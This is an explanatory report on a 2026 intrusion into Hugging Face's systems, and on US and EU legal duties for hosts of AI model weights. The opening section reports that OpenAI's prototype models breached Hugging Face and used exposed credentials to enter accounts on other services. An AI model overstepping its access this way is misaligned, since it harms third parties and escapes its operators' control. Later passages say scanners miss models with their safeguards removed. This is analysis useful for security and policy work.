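On 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that services use to identify themselves. The company found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and it checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data.

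Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day.

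OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but at first neither company realised that they were investigating the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how they found out. After the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI then understood that its models were responsible, and announced this the next day.

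OpenAI has since shut down and encrypted the prototype and blocked researchers' access to it. It also found that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, agreed to assess the models' behaviour. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability and disclosure standards.

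#### The Chinese model in the investigation

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

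Delangue later said his team had used an Nvidia version of a Chinese open model, according to TIKR's *Nvidia Agrees to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*. Nvidia publishes compressed copies of other developers' models, so the model was probably a derivative of GLM-5.2.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they control, but weaker evidence that anyone should be able to download one. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models. A company that joined such a programme in advance could avoid the same delay, though it would still have to send its logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

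#### If the intruder had changed a model

The intrusion could have been much worse if the models had altered public files. At its usual rate, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone would be downloaded more than 14 million times over a weekend. Even allowing for repeat downloads, an altered copy could reach a very large number of companies before anyone noticed.

Users have some protection against altered files. A program can request one exact version of a model, and someone who recorded a file's content hash earlier can check that the file hasn't changed. But Hugging Face's library fetches the latest version unless the programmer specifies another, and if the site were compromised, a hash published there would prove little. Independent mirrors would let users compare their copies with the files on Hugging Face, but would also make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model.

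### Malicious files uploaded as models

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload files, so an attacker can spread malware through the platform without breaking into it. By May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer had found a repository there that imitated a small open-source release from OpenAI. The repository included a script that installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. The safetensors format could not prevent this, because the harmful code was in a separate script that users ran themselves.

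Hugging Face scans uploaded files with ClamAV, an antivirus program. It also lists the functions that a pickle file would call on loading, without running them, and marks the suspicious ones. Outside security companies, including Protect AI and JFrog, run their own scanners, and the site shows the results beside the files. A warning doesn't usually prevent a download, so users have to notice it and act on it.

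The number of malicious models on Hugging Face depends greatly on the definition. Protect AI reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7 per cent of the repositories. Many of these issues may be harmless, since a scanner can flag a risky function that the developer used for an ordinary purpose. JFrog counted only models that carried a harmful payload, and had found about 100 by early 2024. Hugging Face has grown a great deal since both counts, so neither is reliable today.

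None of these scanners tests what a model can do or whether it refuses harmful requests, so a model with its safeguards removed can pass all of them.

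## What does US law require of a platform that hosts model weights?

US law does not require Hugging Face or GitHub to test a model before people can download it, or to remove one because it is dangerous. But as hosts of other people's files, the two companies must report child sexual abuse imagery when they learn of it, remove intimate images that someone posted without consent, and refuse their services to people under US sanctions. They must also act on copyright notices to be protected from certain lawsuits. Congress wrote most of these laws with text, pictures or money in mind, and it is often unclear whether a file of model weights fits their wording.

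### Section 230 and lawsuits over uploads

Section 230, added to the Communications Act in 1996 and titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. Under its main rule, courts may not treat a service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The only duty the section imposes on services is to tell customers that parental-control tools are available.

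Suppose a criminal uses a model from Hugging Face whose safeguards have been removed to write malware, and a victim sues Hugging Face for hosting it. Hugging Face would easily qualify as a covered service, because the definition includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server. The victim would be complaining that the company published the file or failed to remove it, which is the kind of decision publishers make. The weights must also be "information" that somebody else provided. The statute doesn't define "information", but a file of numbers fits the word's ordinary meaning, and the uploader is clearly somebody else.

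The victim's lawyers would probably argue that a model is a product rather than information. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue the company behind Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast users were travelling, because their claim concerned the company's design of the app rather than anything a user had posted. This argument works better against a model's developer than against Hugging Face, which doesn't design most of the models it hosts. The courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers weights.

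For now, a host takes less legal risk by storing a model than by running it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that services remain responsible for information they have developed themselves. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, Hugging Face never handles the output. If Hugging Face runs the model on a server and returns the answer, it is harder to argue that the answer came from somebody else. The developer trained the model and the user wrote the prompt, but the service's computers produced the text. During the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection, but the Court did not rule on the point.

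Recommending a model may also be legally riskier than storing it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and let a lawsuit over a dangerous video challenge proceed. By that reasoning, Hugging Face might be liable for promoting a model even if it could not be sued for hosting it. Other appeals courts have protected platforms from lawsuits over their recommendations.

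Hugging Face can usually leave a harmful model online with little legal risk. It also risks little by removing a lawful one, because Section 230 protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

The protection has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and some sex-trafficking claims. States can't enforce laws that conflict with it, which would hinder any state that wanted to make hosts pay for harm done with a user's model. Where the protection doesn't apply, a claimant still has to show that the host broke a law.

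### Copyright notice and takedown

Copyright is one of those exceptions, and it has its own safe harbour. Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code protects a host from damages for infringing files that its users store. To qualify, the host must register an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and remove infringing material quickly once it knows of it. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it could control.

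If a developer finds an unauthorised copy of its model on Hugging Face, it can send the agent a written notice that identifies the work and the file. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is entitled to act for the copyright owner. Hugging Face then has to remove the file "expeditiously", but the statute sets no deadline in hours or days.

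The uploader can send a counter-notice swearing that the removal was a mistake and agreeing to the jurisdiction of a federal court. Unless the developer goes to court, Hugging Face must restore the file 10 to 14 business days later to keep its protection against a claim by the uploader. Even a mistaken notice can keep a model offline for two weeks or more, which is a long time on a site where developers typically stay with a model for about six weeks.

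#### Whether anyone owns the weights

This procedure is for copyright owners, and it is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in model weights. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights are probably not copyrightable in most cases. US copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office has compared a person prompting an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison applies at least as well to training.

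Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. US copyright doesn't protect a process, system or method of operation, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that the defendants in those cases had usually copied one element, such as an interface, and written the rest themselves. A person who re-uploads a model copies the whole file. Courts do treat copying all of a program's machine code as infringement, even though people can't read it. But programmers write the source of that code, so the comparison doesn't resolve the objection about authorship.

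Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a developer could still enforce its licence as a contract against someone who accepted the terms. It would have much more trouble enforcing the licence against someone who got the file from a third party and never accepted them. Copyright would still cover human-written material in the repository, such as the code and the model card.

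Hugging Face has little reason to test the theory in court. If it removes a file in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure, it is not liable for the removal. If it refuses, it may lose its safe harbour and have to defend its refusal in court. A developer can therefore often get its weights removed without proving that it owns them. Meta sent takedown notices after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the resulting harm, but a developer who sincerely believes that it owns its model would not be.

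A developer whose weights were stolen could also sue the host for misappropriating a trade secret, if the developer had kept the weights confidential. The federal trade-secrets statute of 2016 doesn't count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes, so Section 230 might protect the host from that claim. Section 230 would not protect a host from federal prosecution for knowingly dealing in stolen trade secrets.

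#### Books and pictures inside the weights

Someone whose work was in the training data can also complain. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* concludes that weights can contain copies of works the model has memorised. If a model produces a near-identical picture from a short prompt that doesn't describe it, the picture must exist in some form in the weights. A picture stored as numbers is still a copy, as a JPEG file is. The Office therefore considers that copying such weights can infringe copyright even if the person copying them had no part in the training.

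Developers reply that memorisation is rare and that a model is far too small to contain its training data. One comment to the Office noted that Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 GB, while the smallest version of its training dataset contains around 80,000 GB of images. The model therefore can't have kept every image, but it could have kept some. The Office also cites research in which the open-weight model GPT-J 6B had memorised at least 1 per cent of a dataset of more than 200 million documents.

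Courts have reached different results, on different facts, about whether a model can itself infringe copyright. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge called it "nonsensical" to describe the Llama models themselves as infringing adaptations of books, but the writers who sued had not alleged that the models could reproduce their text. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists did allege that the model retained protected parts of their work, and the judge let their claim proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used the model. The Copyright Office agrees that retention matters and would ask in each case whether the model had retained a substantial part of the work. Fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence, might still apply.

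A complaint that a model's weights contain copyrighted text is much harder for a host to handle than an ordinary one. Hugging Face can remove a pirated book from a repository and leave everything else, but it can't remove a book from a model's weights, so it would have to withdraw the whole model. A notice must also identify the material to be removed, so a notice about one model wouldn't automatically cover the thousands of derivatives that may contain the same passage.

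#### What changed in March 2026

The Supreme Court has since made it less risky for a host to ignore a notice. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies had won $1 billion from an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated complaints of piracy. The Court overturned the finding of liability on 25 March 2026. A company that knows about a customer's infringement is now responsible for contributing to it only if the company also encouraged the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

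The safe harbour is only a defence, so a host doesn't break the law merely by ignoring a notice. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that internet providers would have little reason to keep following the takedown rules. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* expects most services to follow them anyway, as extra protection. That seems likely for Hugging Face and GitHub, because they store the disputed files themselves, whereas Cox only provided a connection. The ruling also left other grounds for liability in place, such as vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the power to stop. Damages can reach $30,000 for each work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and a single model may have memorised many works.

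### Abuse imagery and intimate images

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, and Section 230 gives no protection against prosecution. Under Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider with actual knowledge of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible and preserve the reported material for a year. A provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. The statute expressly does not require providers to search for such material.

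This duty clearly covers an illegal photograph in a dataset on Hugging Face, or an illegal sample image on a model's page. It is much less likely to cover an image model that could produce such pictures. The offences concern a "visual depiction", which includes stored data that can be converted into an image. A prosecutor might use the Copyright Office's reasoning to argue that a model contains any illegal photograph it has memorised. That argument appears to be untested, and it wouldn't cover most of what a model can produce, which doesn't exist until somebody enters a prompt. A host would also take a legal risk by testing a model for such output, because generating an illegal image can be a crime.

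The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images of identifiable people published without their consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Civitai, with its galleries of users' pictures, is clearly such a service, and Hugging Face and GitHub probably are too. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty.

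The Act covers visual depictions, which it defines in the same way as the child-abuse laws. Suppose someone trains an adapter on photographs of a woman so that an image model can produce fake nudes of her, and uploads it with three sample pictures. She can use the Act to make the platform remove the pictures within 48 hours, but not the adapter, which anyone can download and use to make thousands more. The Act also wouldn't have required GitHub to delete the copies of DeepNude that users posted in 2019, because they were programs and models rather than pictures.

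### Export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, and letting people abroad download a file can count as an export. These rules don't cover every model on Hugging Face, because they exclude software and technology that is already "published", as the National Law Review explains. Publishing means making something available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting a file on a public website is normally enough.

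Weights may not count as publicly available under US export rules if the uploader gates them by approving each request by hand, or if the licence forbids users to share the files. An uploader who adds these restrictions for safety could therefore bring a model under export controls that would not apply if anyone could download it. The effect would usually be small, because most unpublished software needs an export licence only for embargoed countries or for particular users and uses.

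In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first export control aimed specifically at model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), to any country. BIS was concerned that foreign militaries and criminals might use such models to develop weapons or attack computer systems. The rule did not cover published weights because BIS judged that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed the risks.

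The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. If a company anywhere published an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would become exempt. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the conditions for control, but it expected some to do so soon.

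BIS never enforced the control. In May 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department issued a press release whose headline announced the rule's rescission. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional audit office, describes the release as announcing that the department would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026, apparently to carry out that plan, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). After GAO issued its decision in May 2026, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies that the rule was still formally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. This matters to companies that send closed weights abroad, but the rule never applied to the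 public models on Hugging Face.

BIS could narrow the exemption for published material. It has already done so for 3D-printed guns, by keeping files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for certain weights would apply directly to public repositories and would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

### Sanctions

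Sanctions bind hosts more directly than any of these laws. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business without permission, and it also enforces embargoes on whole countries. The ban on business with listed parties covers services, and hosting an account can count as a service. The government can impose civil penalties even if the company didn't know it was breaking the rules. The restrictions depend on who receives the service, regardless of how dangerous the model is, so a company could break the rules by hosting a harmless model for a listed developer.

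GitHub had to apply these rules to open-source code in 2022. Tornado Cash was a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to make it harder to trace. On 8 August, OFAC added it to the list, alleging that it had helped launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub removed the project's repositories and suspended the accounts of several contributors. Tornado Cash kept running because it consisted of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody could change or delete.

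Programmers objected that publishing code was different from doing business with a sanctioned organisation. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put a copy of the code back on GitHub for teaching and research. On 13 September, OFAC confirmed in guidance that Americans could copy the code, publish it online and discuss it, as long as they didn't carry out prohibited transactions with Tornado Cash. GitHub restored the repositories later that month, at first in read-only form.

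In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, because nobody owned or controlled them and so they were not property. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling concerned the programs on the blockchain, not the copies on GitHub, so OFAC's guidance remains the more useful precedent for a host.

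If OFAC listed an AI developer, Hugging Face would probably have to close the developer's account and stop providing it with storage. Under the guidance's reasoning, users unconnected to the developer could keep their copies and derivatives of its models online. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, but it is unclear whether published weights qualify. A cautious company might remove all the copies anyway, as GitHub did with the Tornado Cash code before the guidance came out.

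The Commerce Department's separate Entity List has a narrower effect, restricting what Americans may export to the companies on it. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has been on it since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. American platforms can still host Z.ai's published models and American users can download them, though draft rules on hosting Chinese models would be more restrictive.

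Embargoes on countries affect ordinary users. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, and many developers lost access to their private repositories, although public ones stayed available. GitHub then spent about two years seeking permission from OFAC to serve Iran, and announced in January 2021 that it had obtained a licence covering free and paid accounts for individuals and organisations. Such a licence covers only the company that receives it, so Hugging Face would need its own or have to rely on one of OFAC's general authorisations for internet services.

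### State laws on frontier models

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but these laws impose duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

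A company that trained a model of this size and released it on Hugging Face would have to publish the report. Hugging Face would not have to check that the report existed, and it could keep hosting the model without one. The same would apply to versions that other users upload with the safeguards removed.

Microsoft and Nvidia train their own models, so these laws could apply to either as a developer. Owning GitHub or Hugging Face would not make them responsible under these laws for models that other companies trained.

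A separate California law from 2025, AB 853, explicitly covers websites that offer model weights for download. From January 2027, it will bar them from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't label their output as the state requires. It doesn't require hosts to assess whether a model is dangerous.

### The executive order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, doesn't mention hosting platforms. It directs officials to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

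Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, releasing or distributing new AI models. "Distribution" is broad enough to include what Hugging Face does. Before the order, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reports that both a May draft and the final order explicitly forbid that approach, but the clause only provides that this section does not authorise it.

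Officials therefore can't use that section to make Hugging Face get approval before it hosts a model. But the clause only declines to authorise a licensing system and doesn't ban one. It doesn't limit Congress or the states, or take away powers that agencies have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports. The clause is good evidence of the administration's policy in June 2026, but a president can replace an executive order at any time, and this one expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

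### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers it | What a host must do | Does it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | A lawsuit over material from a user | Almost nothing; it protects the host | Probably protects the storage of weights; less likely to protect output from models the host runs |
| Copyright safe harbour (section 512) | A valid notice, or knowledge of infringement | Remove the material quickly to keep the protection | In practice yes, though developers may not own a copyright in weights; memorised works give others a stronger claim |
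| Child-abuse reporting (section 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material | Report it and preserve it for a year | Covers images and datasets; probably not models that could generate such images |
| Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown | Remove the image within 48 hours and look for identical copies | No, only images |
| Export controls | Export of unpublished software or technology | Get a licence where the rules require one | Not if the weights are published; gated or private weights may be covered |
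| Sanctions | Service to a listed person or an embargoed country | Refuse the service or get a licence | Yes, depending on who receives the service and not on what the model can do |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Training a very large model | Nothing as a host | Yes, but the duties fall on the developer |
| California's AB 853, from January 2027 | Knowingly offering a generative AI system without the required labelling | Stop offering it | Yes, by name |
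| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | A developer's decision to take part in testing | Nothing | Covers advanced models, but only through voluntary testing by developers |

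## What does European Union law require of them?

EU law regulates Hugging Face and GitHub mainly as hosts. Under the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, they must let people report illegal material, act on the reports, explain removals to uploaders and hear appeals. The AI Act puts most of its duties on companies that develop AI models and systems, and a platform that only stores another company's model is probably not one of them. Neither law requires a platform to test a model before people can download it.

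### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

The DSA sorts online services into tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. A host stores information for its users. An online platform is a host that also makes the information available to the public. A very large online platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and falls under the strictest rules once the European Commission designates it.

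| Tier | Main duties | Where GitHub and Hugging Face fit |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Accept and decide on notices of illegal content; give uploaders reasons for restrictions; tell the police of suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety; publish a yearly transparency report | Both, for all repositories |
| Online platform | Handle complaints about decisions; take part in out-of-court disputes; give priority to notices from officially approved "trusted flaggers"; explain how recommendations work; publish EU user numbers every six months | Both, for public repositories |
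| Very large online platform | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them; pay for an independent audit; give approved researchers access to data; report twice a year | Neither, on the available figures |

Public repositories belong in the middle tier because anyone can find and download the files. Hugging Face (2023) also described its social posts and discussion threads in comments to the Commission on draft reporting rules, and these fit the tier even more easily. For private repositories, both companies are only hosts.

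A gated repository could be in either tier. Under a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law), material behind a login counts as public if the site admits people automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. A repository whose uploader approves each request by hand is therefore probably outside the middle tier.

Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from the yearly report and most duties of the middle tier. Hugging Face is too big to qualify, with revenue of about €130 million, and so is GitHub, as part of Microsoft.

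#### How a notice works

If a novelist finds a pirated copy of her book in a dataset on Hugging Face, she can send the company a notice with the file's exact location, an explanation of why it is illegal, and her name and email address. Hugging Face must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay and tell her the result. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the company counts as knowing about the file and must remove it quickly or lose its safe harbour. The DSA also forbids governments to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

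If Hugging Face removes the file, it must tell the uploader which law or rule the file broke, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. The uploader has at least six months to complain, and the company can't leave the complaint entirely to software. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users, and people whose notices a platform rejected, can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision isn't binding on either party. Hugging Face's content policy, in a clause quoted by ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*, commits the company to taking part "in good faith".

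These rules also limit how a platform enforces its own policies. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) reserve the right to close an account "with or without cause" and without notice, but in the EU the company generally has to give its reasons. The European Commission found that 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than the law. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures since the DSA took effect, and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them.

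### What the platforms report

GitHub had about 10 to 11 million average monthly users in the EU between August 2022 and January 2023, according to GitHub's *2022 Transparency Report* (2023). Its EU audience would have had to grow more than fourfold since then to reach 45 million, the threshold for a very large platform. Gorman's *Update file dmca.md* gives a figure of 2.14 million for GitLab, a rival code host, in December 2025.

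Hugging Face must also publish its number of EU users, but the figure is not readily available. Its 18 million users worldwide are well short of the 45 million threshold. The DSA also counts people who browse without an account, so its EU count could be higher than the number of account holders there. Platforms may exclude bots if they can identify them without tracking people, so the billions of automated downloads of small models probably don't count toward the threshold.

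Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the list of companies with very large services reached 28 when the three in its title were added. A designated service has to examine risks beyond illegal content, including risks to public security, public health and the protection of women from violence. If Hugging Face were on the list, it would have to consider what people could do with the models it hosts. However, the threshold depends on audience size, so a site with a few million users would have no such duty, however dangerous the open-weight models it distributed. The European Commission (2025) reviewed the designation procedure and the threshold in November 2025, as the DSA required.

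GitHub publishes detailed removal figures, but they are worldwide and don't separate AI models from other projects. It processed 2,661 copyright notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. GitHub took down nearly half of those repositories in August and November, probably because of a few bulk complaints about projects that many users had copied. GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 31,151 projects taken down over copyright, apparently in 2024, and another 30,371 disabled for breaking GitHub's own rules. In 2022 GitHub received only a dozen government takedown requests, all from Russia and Australia.

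When a government shows that content is illegal in its country, GitHub tries to block it only there. A model that broke only German law could therefore remain available to users in France, and a German user could reach it through a connection that appeared to come from France.

The first transparency reports in the EU's standard format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Hugging Face's removal totals, like its EU user count, are hard to find. In its comments on the draft format, the company objected that the categories mixed illegal and lawful material, and asked the Commission not to make platforms decide whether something was "technically illegal", which is especially difficult to judge when the material is an AI model.

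### Can a model be illegal content?

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". Model weights count as information because the definition covers information in any form. The DSA does not itself make any content illegal. In an answer to the European Parliament, Virkkunen (2026), the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that national law and, exceptionally, other EU laws determine which content is illegal. Someone who wants a model removed as illegal content therefore has to identify another law that the model, or offering it, breaks.

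Model weights may contain something illegal. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts produced the lyrics almost word for word. Weights can also contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Both arguments depend on what a particular model has memorised, so a complainant has to show that the model contains the material.

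Laws against hacking tools might also apply. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if the distributor intends it for that use. A model fine-tuned to break into computers and advertised to criminals might qualify, if a court accepted that weights are a computer program. A general-purpose model without safeguards almost certainly wouldn't, because most of what it can do is lawful.

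Without such a law, a model's ability to produce illegal material doesn't make the model illegal. EU law makes it a crime to share a fake sexual image of a real person without consent, if the image is likely to cause serious harm, but that rule covers the image, not the software that made it. Similarly, under a recital to the DSA, a video of a crime is not illegal content merely because it shows a crime, unless some law prohibits sharing it.

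The DSA's definition of illegal content refers to "an activity", which could support a broader reading. The recitals count the sale of non-compliant products as illegal content, even though the advertisement for such a product may be harmless in itself. By that reasoning, a repository offering an AI system that the AI Act prohibits would also be illegal content. This is the most plausible way for the DSA to apply to a tool, but it works only where another law already bans supplying that tool, so it gives Hugging Face no reason to treat every "uncensored" model as illegal.

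A notice about a model will also rarely make it obvious that the model is illegal. A host can check a report of a pirated film by watching the film, but if a user reports that a model could help someone make a weapon, the host would have to test the model and then decide whether any of 27 national laws forbids it. A host that leaves the model online in that situation probably keeps its safe harbour.

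#### The Russmedia ruling

Data-protection law could make this safe harbour less useful. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the marketplace that published it shared responsibility for the woman's personal data and could not rely on the hosting safe harbour. Before publishing an advertisement, such a marketplace must identify whether it contains sensitive data and, if it does, check that the advertiser is the person the data is about or has that person's consent.

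The Court gave weight to the marketplace's terms, which let it use and distribute advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Hugging Face's terms also give the company a broad licence to reproduce and distribute uploads, though mainly to provide its services. If courts applied the ruling to model hosting, Hugging Face might have to check an adapter trained on photographs of a named woman before publishing it. It is uncertain whether courts would do so, because a file of weights does not show anyone's picture until someone runs it.

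### Provider, distributor or neither

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. The supply can be free of charge, but it has to take place in the course of a commercial activity.

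If Alibaba's Qwen team uploads a model to Hugging Face, Alibaba is the provider, because it developed the model and offers it under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's repository is also the provider. Hugging Face is the provider only of models it develops itself, such as its SmolLM series. Microsoft and Nvidia are likewise the providers of their own models, wherever they host them.

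Hugging Face looks more like a distributor. It is a commercial company that sends copies of models to people in the EU and attracts paying customers by doing so. But the definition of a distributor covers AI systems and doesn't mention models. According to the Act's recitals, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A repository that contains only weights has no such components.

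The AI Act gives other reasons to treat a host differently from a shop that sells software. It expressly preserves the DSA's rules on hosts' liability, which would make little sense if storing a file automatically made the host part of the supply chain. Distributors' specific duties, such as checking for the required safety marking and instructions, also apply only to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff or assessing borrowers, so even if a court called Hugging Face a distributor, it would have no extra duties for most of what it hosts.

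The argument is weaker for Spaces, which are small applications that users publish on Hugging Face for anyone to try in a browser. A Space combines a model with an interface, so it is an AI system, and it often runs on Hugging Face's computers. The person who made it is the most natural provider. But that person may be a hobbyist with no commercial activity, while Hugging Face supplies the computing power and lists the Space in its search results. A regulator could reasonably argue that Hugging Face is at least a distributor. No court appears to have decided the point.

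#### The Cyber Resilience Act's answer

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. One of its recitals states that merely hosting such products in open repositories, including on collaboration platforms, does not count as making them available on the market. A repository's operator is a distributor only if it itself supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity.

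This clearly describes GitHub's public repositories, and it supports the same reading of the AI Act, because both laws take the idea of "making available on the market" from the EU's general rules on product safety. It isn't conclusive, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create an exemption by themselves, and the AI Act has no matching sentence. Its closest equivalent is a recital under which publishing AI components in an open repository doesn't by itself count as making money from them. That helps uploaders keep their open-source exemption but doesn't settle the host's role.

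Both companies still have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for software they supply themselves. For example, Hugging Face employs the main maintainers of llama.cpp, so it might have to follow the Act's lighter rules for organisations that support open-source projects. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from December 2027.

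### What model developers owe, and the open-source exemptions

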